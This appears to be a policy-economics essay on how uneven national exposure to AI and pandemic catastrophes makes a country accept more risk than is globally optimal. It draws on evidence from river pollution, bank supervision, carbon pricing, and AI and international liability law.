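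An analyst who is unsure which pattern of harm applies should average the country's shares of the harm before calculating the gap. Suppose two pandemics are equally likely and would kill the same number of people worldwide. The host country would receive 30% of the gain and suffer 1% of the deaths in one pandemic and 6% in the other. Its expected share of the deaths is 3.5%, so its gap is 30 ÷ 3.5, or about 8.6. Calculating a gap for each pandemic first, 30 and 5, and then averaging them would give 17.5, about twice the correct figure.

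A government that is especially averse to large losses may accept even less risk. In the 25-country example, if the catastrophe happens, it faces a 1 in 25 chance of losing 50 million people rather than a certain loss of 2 million. Suppose it regards the larger loss as 48 times as bad as the smaller one, instead of 25 times, perhaps because the country might never recover. It would then accept only about half as much risk, and a gap of 7.5 would fall to about 3.9. This assumes that the global calculation counts every death equally. If the global calculation gave the same extra weight to losses concentrated in one country, the world's limit on risk would fall too, and the gap would stay at 7.5.

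Politicians might also lean the other way. A country in the example escapes 24 catastrophes out of 25, so a government that plans for the most likely outcome would act as if the country were safe.

Better information can widen the gap between the national decision and the global one. If spies learned that hostile hackers had prepared attacks only on other countries, the host country's expected share of the harm would fall. Its government would then have less reason to restrict a dangerous model, even though the danger to the world was the same.

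### Shulman and Thornley's package with Americans less exposed

Shulman and Thornley assumed equal risk for everyone, so their results have to be adjusted if Americans are less exposed:

benefit to Americans = benefit at equal risk × relative exposure

Dividing the package's $400 billion cost by the benefit at equal risk gives the lowest relative exposure at which the package is still worth its cost to Americans.

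| Assumptions | Benefit to Americans at equal risk | Lowest relative exposure that justifies the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, with each year of healthy life worth $100,000 | $412 billion | 0.97 |
| Cautious, counting only Americans already alive | $517 billion | 0.77 |
| Cautious | $646 billion | 0.62 |
| Cautious, but the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | $3.2 trillion | 0.12 |
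| More favourable values throughout | $8.05 trillion | 0.05 |

The first row comes from a footnote in which Shulman and Thornley convert the deaths into years of healthy life. American health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life. At that threshold, the cautious case fails even at equal risk. Shulman and Thornley reply that the threshold has no principled basis, and that adjusting it for inflation and growth since 1995 would more than double it.

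The limits are easier to judge when expressed as deaths. In a catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, a relative exposure of 0.62 would mean about 114 million American deaths. The cautious case fails if fewer Americans than that would die. The more favourable case fails only if the toll would be below about 9 million, which would be remarkably few for a country of 330 million.

At a relative exposure of 0.25, as in 1918, about 46 million Americans would die and the cautious benefit would be $162 billion, well below the cost. But an exposure of 0.25 probably doesn't apply to the whole package. Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the total risk on Toby Ord's figures for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The first two are existential risks. If such catastrophes killed nearly everyone, American exposure to them would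 be close to 1. If the package also lowered each risk in proportion to its size, average American exposure would be at least 13 ÷ 18, or 0.72, even if nuclear war killed no Americans, and the cautious benefit would exceed the cost.

The package might still fail a cost-benefit test because most of its money is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley think there is a significant chance of an engineered pandemic that kills billions without being existential, and Ord's 3% does not include such pandemics. If the package worked mainly by preventing these, and wealth protected Americans from them as it did in 1918, the package would not be worth its cost on the cautious assumptions.

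The calculation also leaves out smaller catastrophes, which the same measures would help prevent. Including them would raise the benefit, especially if Americans were as exposed to them as they were to COVID-19. So lower exposure weakens the cautious version of the argument considerably, but exposure would have to be extremely low to overturn the version Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

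### Do the largest disasters settle the matter?

Extinction would kill so many people that even a small chance of it can outweigh a much larger chance of a survivable catastrophe. Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 10% chance of killing 50 million. The host country would suffer 4% of the deaths in an extinction and 1% of the deaths in the survivable catastrophe.

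| | Expected deaths worldwide | Expected deaths in the host country |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 80 million | 3.2 million |
| Survivable catastrophe | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Both | 85 million | 3.25 million |

The host's combined share is 3.25 ÷ 85, or 3.8%. With 30% of the gain, its gap is 7.8, only slightly more than the 7.5 for extinction alone. If these probabilities are about right, uneven harm barely changes how much risk the host should accept in its own interest.

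The objection depends on the chance of extinction. With the survivable risk unchanged, the combined share falls as extinction becomes less likely:

| Chance of extinction | Host's combined share of expected deaths | Gap with 30% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 7.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.5 |
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 21 |
| 0 | 1% | 30 |

The two risks contribute equally when the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,600. Many published estimates for AI are far higher. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. If such estimates are right, uneven harm from smaller disasters is a minor problem.

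A regulator may not accept the AI estimates, which Shulman and Thornley themselves call the most speculative of those they use. If it dismissed extinction as speculative and counted only its own citizens, it would expect 50,000 deaths instead of 3.25 million. Its gap for the risk it does recognise would be 30.

The regulator's estimate contains two mistakes. The first is leaving out extinction, which removes 80 million of the 85 million expected deaths, a reduction by a factor of 17. National self-interest doesn't explain this omission, because it is bad for the host's own citizens. The second is counting only the host's 1% of the remaining 5 million deaths, which reduces the total by another factor of 100. If the harm from the survivable catastrophe had been spread evenly over the world's population, that factor would have been 25, so the uneven harm makes the regulator's estimate four times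 smaller.

The combined share is also the wrong number for measures that address only one of the risks. Deciding whether to release a model may affect both, but a vaccine stockpile might prevent most deaths in the smaller pandemic and do nothing about a hostile AI system. The host's share is then 1%, even if its government takes extinction seriously.

### Releasing a model once the host country is protected

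Defences at home can widen the gap. Suppose a pandemic would kill 50 million people, including 2 million in the host country, which has 4% of the world's population. If the host built defences that averted three-quarters of the deaths at home, it would suffer 0.5 million of the remaining 48.5 million deaths, or about 1%.

The host's limit on risk rises fourfold, but the world's rises by only 3% because the worldwide toll has hardly changed. If the host's government approves projects four times as risky, as its new limit allows, its citizens face the same expected loss as before the defences existed, while everyone else's expected loss is four times as high. If every country had built equally good defences, both limits would have risen fourfold and the gap would have stayed the same.

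*Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument without the numbers. Many people who work on AI governance now want societies to be more resilient, meaning better able to avoid, resist and repair the harm that AI does. The post supports this but argues that better defences don't give the countries that build AI a "blank cheque" to release models, because the same models can be misused in countries without such defences.

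It lists what those countries often lack, including engineers who can protect and restore hospitals or power grids, good sanitation and health care, reliable supply chains, officials with personal contacts at the AI companies, and competent public institutions. Most of these are hard to speed up because they depend on trust and organisation as much as on technology. The post then considers three reasons for optimism:

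- **Some defences may be easy to develop.** After the attacks of September 11, 2001, most airports adopted similar security procedures. The post finds no comparably simple measure that would be enough against the worst cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
- **Some may be easy to copy.** If one country found a reliable way to mark AI-generated text and images, others could adopt it at once. But most defences rely on complex infrastructure that other countries can't simply copy.
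- **Some may be easy to buy.** The post concedes that this could reduce the risk, but dislikes a future in which companies from rich countries sell protection against dangers that rich countries have mismanaged.

The argument about copying seems too pessimistic for cyberattacks, since a fix to widely used software helps every country that installs it. The argument is stronger for pandemics, where protection depends on hospitals, factories and staff.

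The post presents its views as tentative and notes a problem with its category, since India could probably adopt many defences that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not. In some places, so few people may have the skills to misuse AI that the risk is close to zero, however weak the defences. But attackers can live in other countries. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) describes a report by Anthropic on people who used its model Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The cases involved Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali. None was close to a catastrophe, but they make it harder to assume that a country is safe because few of its own people use AI.

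American policy in 2026 partly fits the post's description. An executive order in early June told agencies to prioritize defending federal computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) adds that developers can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. The voluntary scheme gives American defenders time to prepare before wider release, but neither account mentions a similar test of whether other countries are ready.

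The government asked for more than American readiness before Anthropic's most capable models returned to users abroad. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The news site MeriTalk says the company also added safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Safeguards built into a model protect people in every country where attackers might use it, so they lower worldwide harm without shifting it abroad.

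The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* sets out the drawbacks of letting governments decide what companies may release, proposes ways to improve resilience instead, and discusses why governments have been slow to pay for it. This is compatible with the post's argument if the defences reach other countries. A paper from RAND, an American research organisation, treats resilience mainly as a competitive advantage, because countries or firms that lose the race to build advanced AI could overtake the winners by suffering less disruption. A government that thinks this way has little reason to share its defences with rivals.

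Speed matters as well as sharing. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to AI models with the COVID-19 lockdowns, which gave people time to make and distribute vaccines. It argues that defenders will waste their head start unless someone sorts the flaws that AI finds, develops usable repairs and gets them to the organisations that need them.

Domestic defences also have limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts that the heaviest harm will fall on countries that adopt AI systems built elsewhere, but argues that even well-governed states remain exposed through shared infrastructure, data and supply chains.

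### Bargaining when stakes are unequal

Countries could avoid many of these risks by agreeing on common rules, but they have different reasons to sign because the harm would be uneven. Suppose an AI project would earn the world $100 billion but cause it an expected loss of $150 billion, so the world would be $50 billion better off without it. The host country would receive $30 billion of the gain.

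| Host's share of the expected loss | Host's gain minus its loss | Everyone else's gain minus their loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | −$9 billion | −$41 billion |
| 10% | +$15 billion | −$65 billion |

If the host bore 26% of the loss, it would refuse the project on its own and readily sign a treaty banning it. If it bore 10%, a ban would cost it $15 billion, so it would stay out of the treaty unless it got something in return. The problem is worse when several countries can build the same system, because the one that would lose the least can release it and expose all the others.

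A payment could solve the problem in the second case. Other countries lose $65 billion if the project goes ahead, and the host needs only $15 billion to give it up. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off.

Sharing the cost of protection also becomes harder. The $1 trillion safety measure in Shulman and Thornley's example is worth $646 billion to Americans on the cautious figures, so the United States could pay up to 65% of it. If its relative exposure were 0.25, it would pay no more than 16%, and other countries would have to pay at least $838 billion instead of $354 billion.

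Economists have studied such payments mostly in pollution treaties. Dong's survey of the theory, *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries*, finds that payments do little when countries are alike but often help when they differ, though no general rule has emerged. Identical countries would only be paying one another for the same concession. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* presents a model in which differences between countries have no important effect on how many of them cooperate if they cannot pay one another. Unequal stakes may therefore harm a treaty less than the example suggests, partly because even identical countries are tempted to leave the burden to others.

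How countries divide the money also affects whether they cooperate. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, models countries becoming more unequal while their average stays the same, much as uneven harm spreads out their relative exposure. In the model, well-designed payments increase participation, but several standard ways of dividing the benefits of cooperation do not produce a stable agreement.

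Payments for AI safety would face several obstacles:

- **The countries most at risk may be poor.** Suppose the project would kill 10,000 foreigners in expectation. If their governments value each life at $0.5 million, they would pay at most $5 billion to stop it, which is less than the $15 billion the host wants. At $10 million each, the same lives would be worth $100 billion.
- **Each country would prefer others to pay.** Everyone is safer if the host stops, including countries that contributed nothing.
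- **Payment can reward threats.** A host that expects money for giving up dangerous projects has a reason to start more of them.
- **Promises are hard to check.** Foreign governments may not be able to tell whether a company has stopped work or has only stopped announcing it.

The host could instead promise to compensate foreigners after a disaster, which would turn part of the harm abroad into a cost at home. If it bears a share h of the loss directly and pays for a fraction c of everyone else's, its total share is

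h + c × (1 − h)

In the example with a 10% share, a promise to cover just over 11% of foreign losses would make the host refuse the project. A promise to cover 22% would raise its share of the harm to 30%, equal to its share of the gain. Such promises would work best for moderately large disasters. After a catastrophe that killed 50 million people, the host might be unable to pay the full amount, and no international court could force it to pay what it could.

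Some countries already offer AI companies something in return for protection. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says middle powers (influential countries that are not superpowers) could offer public data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for access to the best American or Chinese models. Such a deal protects the country that makes it but doesn't reduce the risk for others, and Chatham House warns that it would not guarantee access in a crisis. It recommends that middle powers negotiate as a bloc. They have some leverage because AI companies want their trust as customers and also want to avoid system-wide disruption.

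The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that negotiations among countries with different priorities can take a long time, and that common rules limit each country's freedom to experiment. But different priorities can also let two countries strike a bargain without either paying the other. A rich host that expects to escape most pandemic deaths may be heavily exposed to attacks on payment systems, while a poorer country worries more about a pandemic. The host could accept strict limits on models that help people make pathogens, and in return the poorer country could help it track down cybercriminals.

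## Checking whether regulators leave out harm abroad

The gaps calculated so far assume that a government ignores foreigners completely. If it gave them even a tenth of the weight of its own citizens, most of those gaps would shrink a great deal. When a government multiplies every gain and loss abroad by a weight w, its national-global gap becomes

gap = (b + w × (1 − b)) ÷ (h + w × (1 − h))

where b and h are its country's shares of the gain and the harm. The table applies this to a host country with 30% of the gain, 4% of the deaths in an extinction and 1% of the deaths in a pandemic.

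| Weight on foreigners | Gap for extinction | Gap for the pandemic | Pandemic gap ÷ extinction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 30 | 4 |
| 1% | 6.2 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.03 |

With a weight of 10%, the host still accepts too much risk, but uneven harm explains little of the excess. The claim that uneven harm makes national and global interests diverge therefore holds only if governments are almost wholly indifferent to foreigners, or act as if they were. There seems to be no estimate of w for AI regulators, but governments have made similar decisions about rivers, banks and greenhouse gases for decades, and economists have studied those decisions.

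### Rivers that cross borders

Sewage released in the middle of a country dirties the water of fellow citizens downstream, while sewage released just upstream of a border dirties the water of foreigners. If governments cared equally about both groups, rivers should be about as clean near a border as elsewhere, other things being equal.

The economist Hilary Sigman tested whether regulators leave out harm abroad in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2002. She compared international with domestic rivers, using readings that countries send to a United Nations monitoring system. She found evidence of neglect in biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down sewage and other waste. This kind of pollution can travel far enough to harm a neighbouring country. According to Sigman's *Trade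 and Pollution in Shared Resources* (2002), 291 stations reported this measure, 96 of them on rivers that cross or form a border.

*Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap, 2026) summarizes her result as pollution being about 40% higher where rivers leave a country. The estimate is not very secure, because it changes when the analysis allows for fixed differences between countries. Those differences matter because a country that treats its sewage badly everywhere will have dirty water at its borders too. Upstream countries also have a reason to report their cleaner readings, which would hide some of the neglect.

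Even if the 40% figure were firm, we could not infer from it alone how much weight governments put on foreigners. If pollution rises by 0.5% for each 1% fall in the damage a government counts, water that is 40% dirtier means the government counted about half of the damage. If pollution rises by only 0.2%, the government counted less than a fifth.

American states behave similarly towards one another, and the data are better because the government chose many of the sampling sites at random. Grant and Langpap found water quality 3.5% worse in the last 50 miles before a river leaves a state. The gap in the states' oversight of polluting firms was 38%. Grant and Langpap also cite research showing that water quality downstream fell after the federal government handed its powers over pollution to individual states. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of places, because it compares the same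 rivers before and after the decision-maker changed.

Dams give another test, which doesn't rely on countries to report their own pollution. A dam blocks fish, alters the timing of floods and can leave a downstream neighbour with less water. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, mapped 4,594 large dams onto 2,725 areas in 381 river basins. They compared areas within the same basin, allowing for differences between countries, and found that dams were more common upstream of foreign countries. According to the magazine *Resources*, an area upstream of a border has almost twice the reservoir capacity, and the total height of its dams is about 59% greater.

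In some of the estimates, the effect is weaker right beside the border. Olmstead and Sigman think this is because a dam there also benefits the neighbour, for example by controlling floods. The builder then gets only part of the benefit as well as bearing only part of the harm, which brings b/h closer to 1. They believe a project is more likely to pass when some of its harm is left out of the calculation, not that governments look for sites where foreigners will suffer.

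### Banks with foreign depositors and foreign owners

Researchers can use rivers mostly to test whether governments ignore harm abroad. With bank supervision, they can also test what happens when the gain goes abroad. If a supervisor lets a weak bank keep operating, its shareholders profit if it recovers, while depositors, borrowers and the wider economy lose if it fails. Any of these groups can be partly foreign.

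Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, start with a bank that has invested one unit of money. A supervisor who closes it gets the one unit back. If the bank stays open, it returns R with probability λ, and otherwise it returns nothing and causes damage c to the economy. A supervisor of a wholly domestic bank should therefore step in when λ falls below the point where

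λ × R − (1 − λ) × c = 1

To see how much foreign business could matter, they set R at 1.085 and c at 0.5. They assume that deposits and other debt provide 90% of the bank's money and that the supervisor counts only payoffs at home.

| Bank | Chance of failure at which the supervisor steps in |
|---|---|
| Wholly domestic | 5.4% |
| Half of deposits foreign | 7.5% |
| Half of assets (loans and investments) foreign | 6.4% |
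| Half of shares foreign | 2.8% |
| Half of all three foreign | 5.4% |

Foreign deposits and assets make the supervisor too lenient because part of the harm falls abroad, while foreign shareholders make it too strict because part of the gain goes abroad. In the last row, the supervisor counts half of both the harm and the gain, so it reaches the same decision as it would for a domestic bank.

They then looked at 55 banks in which authorities intervened during the crisis of 2007–2009. They measured leniency by each bank's credit default swap spread at the time of intervention, which is the yearly price of insuring the bank's debt against default. A high spread means that the authorities waited until the bank was in bad shape. The average spread was 4.17% of the amount insured.

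As the model predicted, authorities stepped in at higher spreads when more of a bank's deposits or assets were foreign, and at lower spreads when more of its shares were foreign-owned. The pattern held after Beck and colleagues allowed for other features of the banks and countries, for markets anticipating the intervention, and for differences between banks that faced intervention and those that didn't.

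Fifty-five banks in one crisis is a small sample. Banks with a lot of foreign business may also be harder to understand, which could delay even a supervisor who cared equally about people at home and abroad. But that does not easily explain why foreign ownership was associated with earlier intervention, whereas self-interest explains both findings.

The Icelandic banks fit the pattern well. Icelanders owned nearly all of the shares, many of the deposits and assets were foreign, and the supervisors acted late. Beck and colleagues suspect that weak supervision contributed, along with poor incentives. A country would be in a similar position if its citizens owned an AI company that mostly served, and endangered, people abroad. Foreign investors own part of the leading American AI companies, which lowers the American share of the profits and should make American regulators slightly stricter.

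One remedy is to move the decision to a supervisor who answers to all the countries involved. According to Beck and Wagner, a shared supervisor counts harm that crosses borders, but has more trouble suiting countries that differ in their tolerance of risk or their view of the state's role. The euro area moved supervision of its largest banks to the European Central Bank in 2014, but no comparable body supervises AI companies.

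### The social cost of carbon

American climate policy is unusual because officials have stated in writing whether they count harm to people abroad. When agencies compare a rule's benefits with its costs, they use the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne emitted in Ohio warms the whole planet, so agencies have to decide whether to include harm outside the United States, and successive administrations have decided differently.

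The figures stem from a 2007 ruling in which a federal appeals court rejected fuel economy standards because the Transportation Department had put no value on cutting carbon emissions. A 2009 fuel economy rule used a domestic value of $2 a tonne and a global value of $33. The Obama administration then set up a group of agencies, which in 2010 chose a global figure for the whole government. The group estimated that Americans would bear between 7% and 23% of the harm. The lower figure came from a climate model, and the higher one was the American share of world output.

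| | Harm counted | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department, 2009 | Both ways | 2 domestic, 33 global |
| Obama administration, 2010 | World | 21 |
| Obama administration, final estimate for 2020 emissions | World | about 50 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 1 to 7 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | World | 51 |
| Biden's Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | World | 190 |

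The figures are for emissions in different years, in dollars of different years, so small differences between rows mean little. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the old and new methods directly in 2020. At a discount rate of 3%, a tonne emitted in 2020 did $50 of harm worldwide by the old method and $7 of domestic harm by the new one.

This puts the American share of the harm at 14%. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its relative exposure to climate damage, measured in money, would be a little under 0.6. The gap for safety spending would be about 7, because an agency using the domestic figure would reject every measure costing between $7 and $50 a tonne, even though the world would gain from it.

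The first Trump administration also gave a value based on a 7% discount rate, which shrinks future harm much faster and reduced the domestic figure from $7 to about $1. In this case, discounting the future more heavily mattered about as much as leaving out the rest of the world. The increase from $51 to $190 in 2023 came largely from a lower discount rate and newer research on damages. Both of those figures already included harm abroad.

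The general rules are in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on how agencies should analyse regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States". Any effects abroad that they chose to evaluate had to be "reported separately". The first Trump administration relied on this text for its domestic figure.

The Biden administration's 2023 version kept the focus on Americans but let agencies include foreign effects in the main analysis in some cases, such as when harm abroad would eventually reach Americans or was the best available guide to harm at home. Agencies could also include them when counting harm worldwide might persuade other countries to do the same. Legal obligations could also be a reason.

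In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version. He also disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. That May the budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it. An agency writing a binding rule on AI in 2026 under the 2003 text would base its main analysis on American deaths and losses, and could leave foreign ones out altogether. The voluntary agreements between the government and AI companies don't need such an analysis.

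### Should an agency count the world?

One argument for a domestic figure is that Americans bear most of the cost of American rules, they elect the government, and Congress usually writes statutes for their benefit. The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi added that counting foreigners equally would transform policy on immigration and aid if agencies did it consistently. Doing it only for carbon therefore needs a special justification.

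The usual justification for counting harm abroad is that it also affects Americans, who own property and businesses overseas, buy from foreign suppliers, and may have to deal with wars or migration that climate change makes worse. These are good reasons to raise the domestic figure, but they can't justify using the full global one, because much of the harm to a farmer in Bangladesh never affects an American.

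Reciprocity is a better argument for the global figure. If each tonne that Americans cut persuades other countries to cut n tonnes, Americans gain

$7 × (1 + n)

which reaches about $50 when n is 6. The United States emits roughly 13% of the world's carbon dioxide, so everyone else emits nearly seven tonnes for each American one. If all other countries cut their emissions by the same percentage as the United States, Americans would gain about $54 for each tonne they cut. On these numbers, a selfish government should use something close to the global figure if others match its cuts, and the domestic figure if they ignore it.

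How far other countries respond is uncertain. Canada based its own estimates on the American global ones, which is a modest sign of reciprocity. But a shared estimate doesn't guarantee equal emissions cuts. American courts have not settled whether regulators should use the global or the domestic figure. A federal appeals court accepted the global figure in 2016, and a federal judge in California rejected the domestic one in 2020 in a case about methane from public land.

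A moral argument for counting harm abroad is also available, which is that a death there is as bad as one at home. This argument doesn't depend on what other countries do, and it would apply to AI as much as to carbon. The argument from reciprocity might apply to AI more easily in one respect, because only a few countries need to respond to each other. But a government can observe a foreign coal plant by satellite far more easily than it can observe what a foreign AI company is training.

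The swings in American policy suggest that w can change from one administration to the next. In effect, officials used a weight of 1 under Obama and Biden and a weight near zero under Trump, at least on paper. An analyst forecasting how a government will regulate AI should try several weights.

### Whose harm the AI laws count

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk without a territorial limit. The "more than 50 people" killed or seriously injured, or the damaged property, can be in any country. A developer whose safety plan considered only American victims would be applying a limit that the law doesn't contain.

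The definition does exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, an exception that could matter abroad. If the American military or intelligence services lawfully used a model and foreigners died as a result, the risk would not count under this law, however many deaths there were.

New York's RAISE Act began with a similar approach. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damages. It covered only models with some connection to New York, but it did not require the victims to be there. Amendments have since brought the law closer to California's, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

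The European Union's AI Act ties its definition of systemic risk to territory. The risk must come from the most capable general-purpose models and have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can result from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The last phrase has no territorial limit of its own, but it is part of a definition about the European market. The duty to reduce such risks also refers to risks "at Union level".

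Suppose a model helps someone shut down the water supply of a large African city, killing 200 people, with no effect in Europe or America. The death toll is well above California's threshold. Under the European definition, a lawyer would have to show an effect on the Union market, which might be difficult. A pandemic that killed millions outside Europe would meet that definition much more easily, since it would almost certainly disrupt European trade and travel.

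Even with a broad definition, a regulator can still give foreign harm less than its full weight. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It sets no maximum level of risk, so no official has to decide how many foreign deaths would justify stopping a project. Developers send their incident reports to California's emergency services office, but the law does not specifically require them to tell the government of the country where the harm occurred. The delayed warning about the Medicare intrusion in Australia shows why this gap matters.

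The narrower European definition can still protect people elsewhere. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons so that it can sell the model in Europe, it will probably keep that safeguard in the version it sells in Kenya. But people elsewhere may not benefit from a protection that is easy to confine to one market, such as a service that warns European hospitals about new flaws.

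### Duties under international law

States already have a legal duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The best-known early case concerned a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 before an international tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and it imposed controls on the smelter.

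The modern duty is to take reasonable care. A state must regulate dangerous activities, assess their effects and consult neighbours who may suffer, but it is not automatically at fault if something goes wrong. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising pulp mills on a shared river. Argentina received no compensation, and the mill that had opened kept running.

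In the formula, such a duty raises the host's share of the harm only if the host loses something by breaking it. A host gives up little by obeying a duty to inform others, and loses almost nothing by breaking it. The duty can still reduce the total harm, because people who are warned early can protect themselves.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some contaminated farms until 2012 and compensated its own farmers. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing, but within months of the accident governments had agreed a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. It seems reasonable to expect governments to follow the same order with AI, accepting a duty to warn well before a duty to pay.

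### Liability and shared funds

Liability directly raises the host country's share of the harm by making it pay for some of the damage abroad. The law on space objects is the clearest model. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay, without any upper limit, for damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless and even if a private company owned the object. This gives governments a reason to regulate launches, and the United States requires launch companies to carry insurance against claims by third parties.

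The convention's main test came in 1978, when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about a fifth of Canada's costs, without admitting liability.

Paying a fifth of foreign losses would be enough to change some decisions. The host in the bargaining example, with 10% of the loss and 30% of the gain, needed to cover only 22% of foreign losses for its share of the loss to match its share of the gain. But everyone knew whose satellite had fallen on Canada, while after a pandemic, investigators might never prove that a particular model had helped cause it. If foreign claims succeeded only one time in ten, a promise to cover 22% of foreign losses would raise the host's expected share of the loss only from 10% to about 12%.

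Governments took a more cautious approach to nuclear power. The main conventions make the operator of a plant liable without proof of fault, require it to have insurance, and usually send claims to courts in the country where the accident happened. They also let countries cap the operator's liability. A convention on supplementary compensation, in force since 2015, requires the country with the damaged plant to make roughly $400 million available. Member countries then contribute to a shared fund, half of which is reserved for victims outside that country.

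These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a major disaster. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, well over $60 billion, nearly all of it paid within Japan. If an AI disaster caused $1 trillion of harm abroad, a payment of $400 million would cover 0.04% of it and leave the host's share almost unchanged.

A larger shared fund would help victims, but it would make hosts more careful only if contributions rose with the risk each country takes, as insurance premiums do. Contributions to the nuclear fund depend mostly on each country's nuclear capacity, so a country with badly run reactors pays the same as one of equal capacity with good ones. If AI-producing countries paid according to the size of their industries, a host that allowed a riskier model would pay nothing extra beforehand, and the others would share the bill after a disaster.

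Promises to pay can also fail because voters reject them. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in 2008, hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers lost access to their money. Britain and the Netherlands repaid most of them and asked Iceland to cover the guaranteed part. Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011, and in 2013 a European court ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations. Britain and the Netherlands eventually recovered the money from what was left of the bank. Insurance bought in advance, or money held abroad, would be more reliable than such a promise.

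### Access to foreign markets

Foreign governments can instead reduce what the host gains from taking a risk. Suppose releasing an American model would earn the United States $30 billion, half of it from sales abroad, and bring other countries $70 billion in benefits. If foreign governments refuse to admit the model until it is safer, releasing it unchanged would earn the United States only $15 billion. The American gain would fall from 30% to 15% of what the world would have gained with open markets, so the highest risk the American government would accept would fall by half.

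The European Union's AI Act uses this kind of pressure. It covers models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based, and fines on developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. American regulators similarly require foreign satellite companies that want to serve customers in the United States to meet American rules on limiting orbital debris, even if another country licensed the satellite.

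A country that keeps a product out loses the product's benefits. In 2010 India passed a law that let the operator of a nuclear plant recover money from suppliers of faulty equipment after an accident. American reactor companies then stayed away, and India replaced the law in December 2025. In the AI example, countries that blocked the model would give up $70 billion in benefits. The threat of blocking a model works best if the developer believes it and makes the model safer before any country has to act. The threat has little effect on a model that the developer uses only internally.

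Ordinary trade seems to create only weak pressure to limit harm abroad. In her study of rivers shared by trading partners, Sigman found that outside the European Union, when trade was 10% larger relative to the upstream country's economy, pollution at stations below the border was about 1.4% lower. Inside the Union she found no clear effect. The study had only 73 stations, and cooperation on rivers may itself increase trade. A specific condition for entering a market should create more pressure than general goodwill between trading partners, provided that the market is large enough. But the countries with the most to lose from a pandemic often buy very little AI, so losing all their business could have little effect on a host.
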